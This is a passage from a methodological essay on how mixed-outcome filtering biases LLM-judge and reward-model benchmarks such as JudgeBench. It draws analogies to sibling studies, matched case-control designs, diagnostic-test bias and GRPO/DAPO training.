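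The label on such a pair correctly identifies which final answer is right, but the reasoning behind that answer may be no better than the reasoning behind the other. A judge that knows the answer can still choose correctly, while one that looks for errors in the reasoning may find them in both responses. The pair therefore tests knowledge of the answer more than the ability to check an argument. In the hawk example, GPT-4o set up the right integral both times and then stated a value without showing how it got there, and one of the two values happened to match the answer key, which was itself wrong.

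Frick and colleagues imposed their 10% floor partly to exclude lucky guesses, but it is a weak safeguard against them. A generator that guesses among ten options gets at least four of 32 answers right 40% of the time, so the questions it guesses on are kept about as often as they would be with five samples and no floor. With four options, it would meet the floor 97% of the time. A higher floor would exclude more guesses, but also hard questions that the generator occasionally solves properly.

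Guesses and marking errors could together make up much of a benchmark. If the generator in the invented exam guesses among ten options on the 15% of questions it cannot answer, another 61 questions per 1,000 survive. Only 59% of the pairs then come from questions with truly mixed outcomes. The total yield is 23%, close to GPT-4o's 25% on MMLU-Pro, so a reader could not detect the problem from the number of surviving questions.

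### What label audits have found

Land and Bikel looked for label errors in seven benchmarks, including JudgeBench, by testing 114 models of widely varying ability. They fitted two curves to each item, one in which the chance of agreeing with the label rises towards 100% as models get stronger, and one in which it falls towards zero. They flagged the item if the falling curve fitted better, because that means strong models tend to reject the label.

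In JudgeBench, this check flagged 14 of 97 knowledge pairs (14%), 3 of 66 reasoning pairs (5%), 3 of 41 maths pairs (7%) and 1 of 37 coding pairs (3%). Across all the benchmarks, GPT-5.4 classed 81% of the flagged items as mislabeled or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the others. Some flags are probably false alarms, since strong models can agree on a plausible wrong answer to a hard question.

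The authors traced most of the knowledge errors they inspected to answer options that MMLU-Pro's makers had added. They also found a maths pair in which both answers choose the right letter but ignore the instruction to repeat it five times, so the second checker missed at least one such case.

These figures do not measure the filter's effect, because the study did not test the unfiltered MMLU-Pro. *Are We Done with MMLU?* estimates that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors. The 14% in JudgeBench is higher, as one would expect if the filter concentrates errors, but the two studies used different methods and MMLU-Pro introduced errors of its own.

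Human review suggests that label problems now account for most of the best judges' apparent mistakes on JudgeBench. Li and colleagues had a team member examine, without seeing the labels, every pair that GPT-6 or JEV got wrong, and an author settled doubtful cases. GPT-6 missed 24 of the 350 pairs. The reviewers agreed with the label on five of these, agreed with GPT-6 on two and found no clear winner on 17. Of the 15 pairs that both judges missed, six had two acceptable answers and two had none.

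The reviewers may have been too cautious, since they also found no clear winner in two of seven control pairs that both judges had judged correctly. Even so, a difference of one or two points between judges that score above 93% is weak evidence that one is better.

High scores also limit how many labels can be wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 picks the labelled answer in 94.7% of JudgeBench pairs, averaged over both answer orders. If it can only guess when both answers are right, such pairs can make up at most about 11% of the benchmark. At most about 5% of pairs can have reversed labels, unless Opus makes the same errors as the answer key or has memorised the labels.

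Other benchmarks show the same concentration of bad labels among strong models' errors. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, manually reviewed every question that at least one of several leading models got wrong. In SVAMP, a set of simple maths word problems, they found faults in 30 of 300 questions, but those faults caused about three quarters of the models' errors. Faulty questions caused more than half of the errors on most of the 14 text benchmarks they compared this way. The counts of faulty questions are minimums, because the review skipped questions where every model's answer matched the key.

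*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in ImageNet-Hard, a set of images chosen because models tend to misclassify them. Among the five best models, 42% to 48% of errors were on images flagged as mislabeled. Such sets are more exposed to wrong answer keys than JudgeBench is, because they keep questions that models always fail, which JudgeBench's mixed-outcome filter drops.

Because errors concentrate this way, auditors can find them efficiently by starting with strong models' failures. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected set of questions about long documents, started with questions that one system had answered confidently but was marked wrong on. The paper warns that this method leaves the error rate in the whole set unknown.

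Label errors do not always change a ranking. In the medical study, removing all 125 questions with rejected keys raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and barely changed the order. But Land and Bikel found that the reward model Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the flagged labels on preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for its peers, so bad labels raise its score relative to the others. It may have trained on overlapping data.

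### Measurement error in sibling studies

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they compare siblings to test whether an exposure, such as a mother's smoking in pregnancy, affects a yes-or-no outcome in the child. Only families whose children differ in both exposure and outcome determine the result. Westvik-Johari, Håberg and colleagues (2023), in *The challenges of selective fertility and carryover effects in within-sibship analyses*, point out that this makes such studies especially vulnerable to anything that changes the number of these families, including misclassification.

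In an invented example of 1,000 sibling pairs, neither child is exposed in 900 pairs, both are in 60, and only one is in 40. Each child's recorded exposure has a 2% chance of being wrong. About 38 of the 960 pairs with matching exposure are then recorded as differing, as are about 38 of the 40 pairs that really differ. So about half of the pairs recorded as differing actually match. In an ordinary cohort of the same 2,000 children, only 19% of those recorded as exposed would be unexposed.

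The false pairs carry no information about the exposure's effect, so random errors of this kind pull the estimate towards no effect. Pairs of two correct answers similarly pull a judge's score towards 50%.

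## What matched and discordant-pair studies say about the population described

Sibling studies rely on families whose children differ, much as these judge benchmarks rely on questions a generator answers both rightly and wrongly. Epidemiologists and economists have worked out which families such studies describe, and most of their results also apply to judge benchmarks.

### Why only discordant pairs carry information

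A case-control study compares people who have a disease (the cases) with people who do not (the controls), to see whether an earlier exposure, such as smoking, was more common among the cases. The comparison can mislead if the groups differ in other ways. If the cases are older, for instance, age may explain both the smoking and the disease. In a *matched* case-control study, researchers therefore pick a control of the same age and sex for each case and compare the two people in each pair.

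An invented study of 200 pairs might give these counts.

| | Control exposed | Control not exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Case exposed | 30 | 40 |
| Case not exposed | 20 | 110 |

In 140 of the pairs, either both people were exposed or neither was. Exposure cannot explain why only one of them fell ill, so these concordant pairs carry no information about its effect. In the remaining 60 pairs, which are discordant, only one person was exposed. If exposure made no difference, the exposed person would have fallen ill in about 30 of these pairs, but did so in 40.

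McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, checks whether such a split is more uneven than chance would produce. If only the case was exposed in b pairs and only the control in c pairs, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c).

McNemar's statistic here is 20²/60, or 6.7, and chance alone would produce a value at least that large about one time in 100. The ratio b/c, which is 2 here, estimates the odds ratio, the factor by which exposure multiplies the odds of disease. Adding 1,000 pairs in which neither person was exposed would not change either figure.

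*Conditional logistic regression* extends this method to larger groups and to exposures that vary by degree. It gives every matched group its own baseline risk and assumes that an exposure x adds βx to the log odds of disease. If exactly one person in a pair is ill, the probability that it is the first person is

exp(βx₁) / (exp(βx₁) + exp(βx₂)).

The baseline risk cancels out, along with the effect of anything the two people share, measured or not. If x₁ and x₂ are equal, the probability is one half for every value of β, so concordant pairs do not help to estimate β. The probability has the same form as the Bradley-Terry formula for training reward models, with βx in place of the score, so offsets between questions cancel out there too.

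A sibling comparison treats each family as a matched group. Researchers compare exposed and unexposed children of the same parents, which removes the influence of the home, the parents' education and much else the children share. In a judge benchmark, each question corresponds to a family and its answers to the siblings. Correctness is the exposure, and the judge's score or verdict is the outcome.

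### Selecting on correctness and selecting on verdicts

Benchmark builders select on correctness when they keep only questions with both a right and a wrong answer. Whoever scores the judge may then also select on its verdicts, by dropping pairs in which it rates both answers the same. Sjölander, Öberg and Frisell (2022), in *Generalizability and effect measure modification in sibling comparison studies*, point out that conditional logistic regression on a yes-or-no outcome similarly selects twice, because it uses only "doubly discordant" families, whose children differ in both exposure and outcome.

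Dropping ties can greatly change a judge's score. The table covers the three imaginary judges from earlier, which accept or reject answers one at a time and all have a pair accuracy of 75%. A pair is tied if the judge accepts both answers or rejects both.

| Imaginary judge | Tied pairs | Score if ties are errors | Score if ties count half | Score if ties are dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (accepts 97% of right answers, rejects 53% of wrong ones) | 47% | 51% | 75% | 97% |
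| Original (80% and 70%) | 38% | 56% | 75% | 90% |
| Strict (53% and 97%) | 47% | 51% | 75% | 97% |

The original judge ranks first if ties count as errors and last if they are dropped. Dropping ties favours judges that rarely reach different verdicts on a pair but are nearly always right when they do. Each judge's score then describes a different set of pairs, so the scores are not comparable even on the same benchmark.

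Medical researchers have the same difficulty with unreadable scans. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, describe a meta-analysis of heart artery scans in which the area under the ROC curve was 0.93 when unreadable results were counted as errors, and 0.96 to 0.99 under other treatments, such as leaving them out. They recommend counting unreadable results as errors to avoid overstating accuracy. JudgeBench's rule for ties and changed verdicts is similarly strict.

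### Which families a sibling study describes

Sjölander and colleagues use a causal diagram to analyse the selection on exposure. Arrows run from the factors a family shares, U, to each child's exposure and outcome, and from each child's exposure to that child's own outcome. Arrows also run from the children's exposures to S, which indicates whether the family enters the comparison. A family enters only if its children's exposures differ.

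The families in the comparison differ from the rest in their shared factors, because those factors influence exposure and exposure determines which families are included. This difference doesn't matter if exposure has the same effect in every family. But if the effect depends on the shared factors, the comparison estimates it for an unrepresentative group of families. In a benchmark, the shared factors include a question's subject and difficulty. These affect the generator's success rate, and therefore whether the question passes the filter. They may also affect how well the judge can tell right answers from wrong ones.

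The usual analysis fits a regression with a separate baseline for each family and a single effect of exposure for all of them. Suppose the true effect is β(U), which varies between families. For an ordinary linear regression, Sjölander and colleagues show that the estimate from a very large study approaches a weighted average,

E[w(U) β(U)],

with weights

w(U) = (n − 1) Var(X | U) / E[(n − 1) Var(X | U)].

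Here n is the number of siblings, and Var(X | U) is the variance of exposure among children in families of type U. Families get more weight if their children's exposures tend to vary more. If all the children in families of some type would have the same exposure, the variance is zero and those families get no weight.

Their example shows how far this can move a result. U follows a standard normal distribution, and the effect of exposure in a family equals its value of U. Half the families therefore have a positive effect and half a negative one, and the true average is 0. The variance of exposure rises with U according to Φ(U) + 0.2, from 0.2 at one extreme to 1.2 at the other. Families with positive effects then count for more, and the estimate approaches

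E[(Φ(U) + 0.2) U] / E[Φ(U) + 0.2] = 0.28 / 0.70 = 0.40.

In 1,000 simulated studies of 1,000 families each, the estimates averaged 0.40, and almost none of their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value of 0. Including more families in each study would have narrowed the intervals without reducing the bias.

The exposure in this example is continuous, so no two siblings have the same exposure and every family with at least two children is included. The example shows that including every family is not enough if some count for more than others, although some researchers had argued that a continuous exposure helps a sibling study apply to the wider population. Similarly, a judge benchmark can sample so many answers that nearly every question qualifies, and its results can still reflect an unrepresentative mix of questions. Grading programs by the share of tests they pass, instead of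 as right or wrong, would not necessarily solve the problem either.

#### The same weights in a benchmark

If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong answer as 0, the variance of correctness among a generator's answers to a question is p(1 − p), where p is its success rate on that question. If every question has the same number of answers, the factor n − 1 in Sjölander and colleagues' formula cancels out, leaving weights proportional to p(1 − p). A benchmark that uses every correct-incorrect pair weights questions the same way.

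Averaging the score difference over all pairs of a right and a wrong answer to the same question gives the same estimate as a regression with a separate baseline for each question, in each sample as well as on average. A question with r right answers out of k supplies r(k − r) pairs, and the regression gives it a weight of r(k − r)/k. Since k is the same for all questions, the two sets of weights are proportional.

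Sjölander and colleagues state that, despite the weighting, the estimate approaches the plain average over families if the effect of exposure is independent of (n − 1) Var(X | U). A lack of correlation is enough, because the bias equals the covariance of the two divided by the mean of (n − 1) Var(X | U). The gap between a filtered benchmark and the whole exam has the same form, with retention probability in place of the variance.

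To avoid bias in a benchmark, the judge's accuracy must therefore be uncorrelated with p(1 − p), which is a weaker requirement than equal accuracy on easy and hard questions. If accuracy rises linearly with p and the exam's questions are spread symmetrically around p = 1/2, the errors at the two ends cancel. Zhou and colleagues' finding that judges accept more right answers on easier questions therefore implies a bias mainly when the exam has more easy questions than hard ones for the generator, or the reverse.

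Sjölander and colleagues also propose a remedy, a regression that uses the average and spread of exposure within each family as a proxy for the shared factors. In their simulation, a flexible version of this model brought the linear estimates to within about 0.01 of the true value. They warn that it is less reliable when exposure is either present or absent. If every child in a family was exposed, the model has to predict what would have happened without exposure entirely from other families. Correctness is also a yes-or-no exposure, so for a question that the generator always gets right, the model would have to predict from other questions how the judge would treat a wrong answer.

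### How much the selection mattered for Head Start

*Selection into Identification in Fixed Effects Models, with Application to Head Start* (Miller, Shenhav and Grosz, 2023) shows that the problem can be large in real data. Head Start is a federally funded US preschool programme, mainly for children in poverty. Several well-known studies estimated its long-term effects by comparing children who attended with siblings who did not, and the paper re-examines this approach.

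A "switcher" family is one in which some children attended and others did not. In the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running household survey, only 1,098 of 5,355 children with siblings belonged to such families. The comparison left out 93% of the white children and 62% of the black children.

In the working paper that preceded the article, Miller, Shenhav and Grosz (2019) report that a family was more likely to be a switcher if its chance of attending was close to one half, and if it had more children. Similarly, a question is more likely to be retained if the generator's success rate on it is close to one half, and if the generator answers it more times.

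The ordinary sibling comparison suggested that Head Start raised the share of white children attending some college by 12 percentage points. When Miller and colleagues reweighted the families to resemble those of all white participants, the estimate fell 83%, to 2.1 points (standard error 5.9) in the published version. The working paper had reported 2.6 points (standard error 6.2).

The reweighted estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about −9 to 14 points, which includes the original 12. But both estimates come from the same children, so their difference is more precise than either estimate and was statistically significant at the 5% level.

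Family size explains much of the change. Head Start appeared to help children in larger families more, possibly because their parents had less time for each child, and larger families were also more likely to be switchers. The effect was therefore related to selection, which violates the condition for an unbiased estimate. Reweighting does not always change estimates this much. In a second survey, it cut an estimated gain of 8.5 points in high-school completion by 44% but barely changed the estimated effect on poor health.

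To reweight, Miller and colleagues use a family's recorded characteristics to estimate the probability that it belongs to the population of interest and the probability that it is a switcher. They weight each switcher family by the first probability divided by the second, so a family of a kind that rarely switches counts for more. This works only if, among families with the same recorded characteristics, the effect of Head Start is unrelated to switching.

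They also distinguish the bias caused by missing families from the bias caused by unequal weights among those that remain. Correcting only the weights among switchers was not enough, and in their applications the missing families caused the larger bias. Missing questions likewise cause the larger bias for judge A in the invented exam. If a benchmark uses every pair, the judge's score is almost four points too low. Taking one pair per surviving question corrects less than one of those points, and the rest of the error comes from filtering out questions.

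Economists seldom report enough to assess this bias. Of the 35 articles with a yes-or-no treatment in Miller and colleagues' survey of leading journals, about a third gave the number of families or children the estimate was based on, and only one compared switchers with other families. Benchmark papers could easily report the equivalent information, which is how many times the generator answered each source question correctly, including the questions they discarded.

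### Why a medical test can look too good or too bad

A judge is also like a medical test, since it is meant to tell right answers from wrong ones as a test is meant to tell sick people from healthy ones. Studies of medical tests can overstate or understate how accurate the tests are, depending on how researchers choose the people to compare.

Studies often overstate a diagnostic test's performance when they compare severely ill patients with healthy volunteers, because both groups are easy to classify. In practice, doctors use tests on people whose condition is unclear. Researchers call this source of overstatement *spectrum bias*. *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests* (Lijmer, Mol and colleagues, 1999) examined 184 studies. Those that recruited patients and controls separately overstated performance about threefold, compared with studies that tested one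 group of people before knowing who was ill.

The threefold difference is in the diagnostic odds ratio, which multiplies the odds that the test is positive for a sick person by the odds that it is negative for a healthy one. If a test is right for 80% of sick people and 80% of healthy people, a threefold overstatement makes it look right for about 87% of each. A later review, *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2006), estimated that comparing severe cases with healthy controls overstates the ratio almost fivefold. But the 95% interval ran from 0.6 to 37, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

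Diagnostic accuracy also depends on which patients a study includes. Pavlou and colleagues cite a review of MRI scans for ruptured breast implants, in which measured accuracy was 14 times higher in studies of women with symptoms than in studies of women without them. They note that some researchers prefer the term "spectrum effect", because each result can be correct for the group that the study tested. Similarly, a judge's score on filtered questions can be correct for those questions.

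Matching can have the opposite effect. If a disease is more common in old age and a blood marker rises with age, the marker identifies patients partly because they are older. Choosing controls of the same age as the cases removes that advantage. Considine (2019), in *The Search for Clinically Useful Biomarkers of Complex Disease*, explains that matching makes controls resemble cases in everything related to the matching factor, so a valid marker looks weaker than it is.

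In *Biases introduced by choosing controls to match risk factors of cases* (2012), Fan, Feng and colleagues measured the problem in simulated data and in data on critically ill patients. Standard analyses of matched samples understated how well a marker worked alone and overstated, by two to ten times, how much it added to known risk factors. In some examples, matching reversed the ranking of two markers.

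#### Comparing like with like

The remedy is to adjust for the matching factors in the analysis. Janes and Pepe (2008), in *Matching in studies of classification accuracy*, find this essential, although matching is often the most efficient way to choose controls. They describe how to do it in an earlier working paper, *Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy Using the Covariate-Adjusted ROC Curve* (Janes and Pepe, 2006). They compare each case only with controls who have the same value of the matching factor, such as age, and then average the results across the cases.

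One of their examples is PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer. Older men have higher PSA levels and more cancer, so part of the accuracy shown by an ordinary ROC curve comes from age. The adjusted curve shows how well PSA separates men with cancer from men of the same age without it. Matching on age does not change this curve, because the cases are still a random sample of men with cancer, and the controls at each age are still a random sample of men that age without it.

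In *A concordance index for matched case-control studies with applications in cancer risk*, Brentnall, Cuzick and colleagues (2014) define the index as the probability that a case has a higher score than its own matched control, with ties counted as half. If right answers are the cases and wrong answers to the same question are the controls, this index equals pair accuracy.

Brentnall and colleagues tested a risk score based on smoking, family history and three other factors on 579 lung cancer patients, each matched with two controls of the same sex and similar age. The concordance index within matched sets was 0.80, but an analysis that ignored the matching gave about 0.7. Differences in a judge's typical score from one question to another lower its pooled ROC area in the same way.

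The simplest use of the index assumes that it is the same in every matched group, in which case the mix of groups does not matter. The lung cancer data did not fit that assumption, because the index was 0.84 for people under 70 and 0.74 for older people. Brentnall and colleagues therefore recommend reporting it separately for groups that differ clearly. A judge's pair accuracy probably also varies with question difficulty. If so, an overall figure has a definite meaning only when it is reported with the weight given to each kind of question.

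### Which comparison fits same-question pairs

The comparison to spectrum bias would fit a benchmark that took its right answers from questions the generator always gets right and its wrong answers from questions it always fails. A judge could score well on that benchmark just by recognizing hard questions. Pairing right and wrong answers to the same question prevents this, and the mixed-outcome filter removes the questions that would make the shortcut easiest.

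The findings on matched tests fit better, but they describe two different problems. The first is the bias that comes from ignoring the matching, which pair accuracy avoids because it compares answers within each question. The second is that pair accuracy doesn't measure how well a judge can tell which questions the generator tends to get right, and this would be true even if every question supplied a pair.

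The closest analogy to the benchmark filter is a sibling study, in which each comparison within a family is fair but only some families can supply one. Matched case-control studies are less similar because researchers start from a representative group of cases and lose few of them, since they can usually find a control of the right age for almost every case. A benchmark loses every right answer to a question that the generator never answered wrongly, and most right answers are to easy questions.

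Even without a filter, there are several reasonable ways to average over questions. The table gives pair accuracy in the invented exam for judge A, which does best on easy questions.

| How the pairs arise | Weight of each question | Judge A |
|---|---|---|
| Random question, then one right and one wrong answer to it | equal | 74.5% |
| Random right answer, then a wrong answer to the same question | p | 82.1% |
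| Random wrong answer, then a right answer to the same question | 1 − p | 59.8% |
| Benchmark with k = 5, one pair per surviving question | 1 − p⁵ − (1 − p)⁵ | 71.5% |
| Benchmark with every correct-incorrect pair | p(1 − p) | 70.8% |

The second row corresponds to Janes and Pepe's adjusted curve, which averages over the cases. A developer worried that a judge will pass over good answers might want that figure, while one worried that bad answers will beat good ones might prefer the third row. The two rows differ by 22 points for the same judge, exam and generator. Neither benchmark score matches any of the first three rows, so a benchmark score should come with a description of the population it covers.

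### Where the analogy with siblings fails

A sibling study of preschool is limited to the children each family has, but benchmark builders can sample more answers to a question. They could keep sampling each question until it yields both a right and a wrong answer. Taking one pair from each question would then give equal weight to every question with a success rate strictly between 0 and 1, although questions where one outcome is rare would need many samples.

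Benchmark builders also know much more about the selection. Miller and colleagues had to infer from family characteristics how likely each family was to be a switcher. The builders wrote the filter, and they can use the number of right answers to each question, including the discarded questions, to roughly estimate how likely it was to pass. They therefore do not need to assume that they have recorded every characteristic that affects selection.

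The analogy also fails for questions that the generator always answers correctly. Economists can reasonably ask what would have happened if a child who attended Head Start had stayed at home. But if a generator never answers a question wrongly, the judge has none of its wrong answers to evaluate. Benchmark builders can take a wrong answer from another model or write one themselves, but the score then measures how the judge handles mistakes that the generator didn't make.

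Sibling studies usually try to estimate a causal effect, so they assume that no unmeasured difference between siblings affects both exposure and outcome. Right and wrong answers to the same question may also differ in length or tone, and a judge may respond to those features instead of the mistake. The score is still accurate for a developer who only wants to know how often the judge picks right answers from this generator. It is a problem if the developer takes the score as evidence that the judge can detect mistakes, or expects the same score with a generator whose wrong answers look different.

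Sjölander and colleagues also assume that one sibling's exposure does not affect another's outcome. A reward model satisfies this assumption because it scores each answer separately, but a judge that reads two answers together does not, since its assessment of one may depend on the other. Such a judge gives a single preference, and its score describes its behaviour only when it sees both answers.

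### The estimand

The *estimand* is the exact quantity, in a stated population, that a score is meant to estimate. For a benchmark that draws k answers to each question and takes one random pair from each question that qualifies, it fits in one sentence:

Pair accuracy estimates the probability that the judge prefers a random correct answer to a random incorrect answer by the same generator to the same question. It averages this probability over the source questions, weighting each by its chance of being retained, 1 − p^k − (1 − p)^k, where p is the generator's probability of answering that question correctly and k is the number of answers sampled.

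If a benchmark uses every correct-incorrect pair, each question's weight becomes p(1 − p), where p is the generator's probability of answering it correctly. In Preference Proxy Evaluations, the weight is usually the probability that the generator gets between 4 and 28 of 32 answers right. In all of these benchmarks, "correct" means that the checking program accepted the answer, so the score partly reflects labeling errors.

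JudgeBench's knowledge section has a fixed quota that makes every discipline count equally, so a question's probability of being retained determines its weight only relative to other questions in its discipline. A judge's score on that section describes this mix of GPT-4o's answers, under JudgeBench's rule for ties and changed verdicts.

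## When the filtered questions are the right ones to test on

In best-of-N selection, a developer samples several answers to a question and submits the one a judge prefers. The judge can affect whether the submitted answer is right only when some of the answers are right and others are wrong. The mixed-outcome filter keeps these questions, so its weighting can be correct for best-of-N selection, even though it distorts a score over the whole exam.

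### Picking one answer out of N

If the generator's success rate on a question is p, its N answers are all right with probability p^N. They are mixed with probability R = 1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N, which is the retention probability with N in place of k. Let W be the chance that the judge picks a right answer from a mixed group. The share of questions that end with a right answer is then

E[p^N] + E[R W],

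where both averages run over all questions. The first term is the same for every judge, so two judges can differ only in how they handle mixed groups. A benchmark that draws N answers per question, from the same generator and on the same prompts, can therefore drop the uniform groups without losing anything the developer needs to compare judges.

With N = 2, this argument covers pair accuracy too, because a mixed group of two is a correct-incorrect pair. The gain over picking at random is

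E[2p(1 − p)] × (A − 1/2),

where A is the judge's pair accuracy with each question weighted by p(1 − p). In the invented exam of easy, middling and hard questions, a random pick is right 65.8% of the time. Judge A led judge D by one and a half points over the whole exam but trailed it on the benchmark. In best-of-2 selection, judge A raises the share of right answers to 69.0% and judge D raises it to 69.5%. The filtered score identifies the better judge for this use, and the score over all questions identifies the worse one.

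A pair test fits larger groups less well because they rarely contain equal numbers of right and wrong answers. With N = 5 in the invented exam, all five answers are right on 47% of questions, all five are wrong on 20%, and the group is mixed on 33%. The table shows what the mixed groups contain and how often the reward model from the earlier normal example, which has 80% pair accuracy, would pick a right answer.

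| Right answers among five | Share of mixed groups | Random pick is right | Reward model's pick is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 20% | 56% |
| 2 | 16% | 40% | 79% |
| 3 | 18% | 60% | 91% |
| 4 | 44% | 80% | 97% |

Pair accuracy is 80% in every row, so it is a poor guide on its own to how often the final answer will be right. Preference Proxy Evaluations suits this use better because it keeps all 32 answers to each question. Frick and colleagues plot the quality of the chosen answer as the number of answers to choose from grows from 1 to 32. On the Python exercises, many reward models' choices improved at first and then got worse. A pair test would not reveal this decline, which happens because a larger group is more likely to include a wrong answer that the reward model overrates.

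However, their extra limits weaken the match. In the invented exam, 84% of groups of 32 answers are mixed, but only 21% of questions have between 4 and 28 right answers. The lower limit removes about nine in ten of the hard questions with mixed outcomes. The removed questions have one to three right answers among 32, and on these a good judge could improve most on a random pick.

The defence also holds only if the benchmark's prompts, generator and number of answers per question match the developer's own. JudgeBench uses exam questions and GPT-4o's answers from 2024, probably five per question. A developer who samples 16 answers to each customer question from a current model differs on all three, and would get a different set of mixed questions, with different mistakes in the answers.

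### Training on groups of answers

Reinforcement learning offers a second defence. GRPO, the training method described earlier, gives answer i in a group an *advantage* of

(rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

where r is the list of rewards in the group and std is their standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative ones less likely. If a program gives every right answer the same reward and every wrong answer another, a group of 16 with one right answer gives it an advantage of 3.87 and each wrong answer −0.26. A uniform group contributes nothing, because every reward equals the mean.

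*DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, turns this into a filter. Its *dynamic sampling* draws 16 answers per prompt, discards prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong, and keeps sampling new prompts until the batch is full. The researchers added several changes to GRPO one after another, testing them on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Dynamic sampling came last and raised the score on AIME 2024, a maths competition, from 42 to 50. That was the largest single gain, although the gain from each change might have been different if they had been added in another order.

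Training therefore applies the same filter as the benchmarks but weights the questions differently. In a group with a share p̂ of right answers, the absolute values of the advantages sum to 2k√(p̂(1 − p̂)). A benchmark that uses every correct-incorrect pair weights each group in proportion to p̂(1 − p̂), so groups with mostly right or mostly wrong answers have more relative weight in training than in such a benchmark.

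The set of mixed prompts also changes during training. *PAPO* (2026) reports that the share of answers with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69% as a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved. A benchmark built from the model's answers at the start of training would cover fewer and fewer of the prompts that still affect it.

*Reinforce-Ada* (Xiong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) argues against discarding uniform groups, because most of them result from drawing too few answers. On a set of maths problems, a small Qwen model solved 26.5% in one attempt but 81.3% at least once in 256 attempts. Discarding the problems a model appears unable to solve could mean that it never learns to solve them, so *Reinforce-Ada* draws more answers to hard prompts instead. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps DAPO's filter but gives extra weight to rare right answers on hard prompts. Both approaches would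 favour a benchmark with more hard questions than the usual filter retains.

### False signals from uniform groups

DAPO can discard groups of answers that are all right or all wrong because a program has already checked each answer against a key. Developers often use a reward model because they have no such program. The reward model's scores vary even when every answer in a group is wrong, so the group still affects training.

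If four wrong answers score 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51, GRPO gives them advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, the same as if the scores were 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) explains this by splitting each score into true quality and noise. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the noise when true quality hardly varies. If only correctness matters, true quality does not vary at all in an all-wrong group, so the whole signal is noise. With a Bradley-Terry reward model, removing the division improved both the quality and the variety of the trained model's answers.

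Removing it only makes a false signal smaller. *CoRPO* (2025) points out that a wrong answer gets a positive advantage whenever it scores above its group's average, which is common early in training and on difficult tasks. In an all-wrong group, at least one answer must score above average unless all the scores are equal.

Majority voting, which some developers use as a reward when they have no answer key, has the same problem. *TRUER* (2026) describes a group of 32 answers in which 18 share one mistake, 10 are right and 4 contain other mistakes. Voting rewards the 18 and discourages the 10. If the 10 had also been wrong, voting would still have rewarded the 18, even though the group would have had no right answer to reinforce.

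How much reward errors harm training depends on their pattern. Random errors largely cancel over many groups of answers, while the effect of a steady preference for confident wrong answers accumulates. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses which errors matter in a simplified training setting. An overrated answer does little damage if the language model almost never writes it, or if its score is still below the model's average. But a bad answer with a middling score can delay learning for arbitrarily long if the model starts out much more likely to write it than the best answer. Hard questions meet this condition because the right answer is rare at first.

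A scoring error can even help, because scoring an answer too low when it is only fairly good can steer the model towards a better one. Pair accuracy counts helpful and harmful misrankings equally.

In the invented exam, 11% of groups of 16 would be all wrong and 26% all right. A mixed-outcome benchmark contains neither kind, so it cannot test how a reward model would affect training on more than a third of the groups. RewardBench 2 (Malik et al.) covers part of this gap with 102 questions that have several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Its scoring on these questions depends partly on whether the gap in reward between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. It has no corresponding test for equally wrong answers.

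### Uses that depend on the excluded questions

The defence fails whenever a judge has to rate how good an answer is rather than pick the better answer. Suppose a judge grades every answer correctly when a group of five contains both right and wrong answers, but accepts all five when they are all right or all wrong. It would score 100% on a mixed-outcome benchmark and 80% in best-of-5 selection on the invented exam, the highest result any judge could achieve there.

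The same judge would grade single answers poorly, because it would accept every answer to the 20% of questions on which all five answers are wrong. A developer who used it to measure the generator's accuracy would get 86% instead of the true 66%. If the developer used it to filter training data, 23% of the accepted answers would be wrong.

A benchmark filtered this way would also be useless for deciding when a system should abstain, meaning decline to answer because none of its attempts is good enough. The clearest cases for abstaining are questions where every attempt is wrong, and the filter removes all of them.

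A developer who builds training data by keeping the judge's highest-scoring answer to every question is doing best-of-N selection, so the filtered score is suitable for comparing judges. But each question with only wrong answers adds a wrong answer to the data, whichever judge the developer chooses. A minimum score could keep those answers out, but the developer would then need to know how the judge scores answers to all-wrong questions.

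### Do benchmark scores predict results?

If the defence is right, accuracy on pairs should predict best-of-N results better than it predicts training results, and its predictions should improve when the benchmark's prompts and generator match those the reward model is used with. Researchers have tested parts of this since 2024, mostly by scoring a set of reward models on a benchmark and then using each one to select answers or train a model.

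#### Selection and training

In an early test, Wen, Lou and colleagues (*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, 2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of deliberately reversed labels. Each model served in turn as the ground truth for the other nine, which gave 90 combinations. Accuracy on the original RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with performance in best-of-N selection and 0.61 with performance in training with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method. Reward models with similar accuracy could still produce quite different results.

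Malik and colleagues found a stronger link for selection. They used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers from one 8-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3, on seven sets of tasks. The reward models' average results on these tasks correlated at 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores. Most of the benchmark's questions did not appear in the tasks, so the link can be strong without an exact match of prompts. The wide range of reward models probably raised the correlation, because a benchmark can separate very good models from very bad ones more easily than it can rank similar ones.

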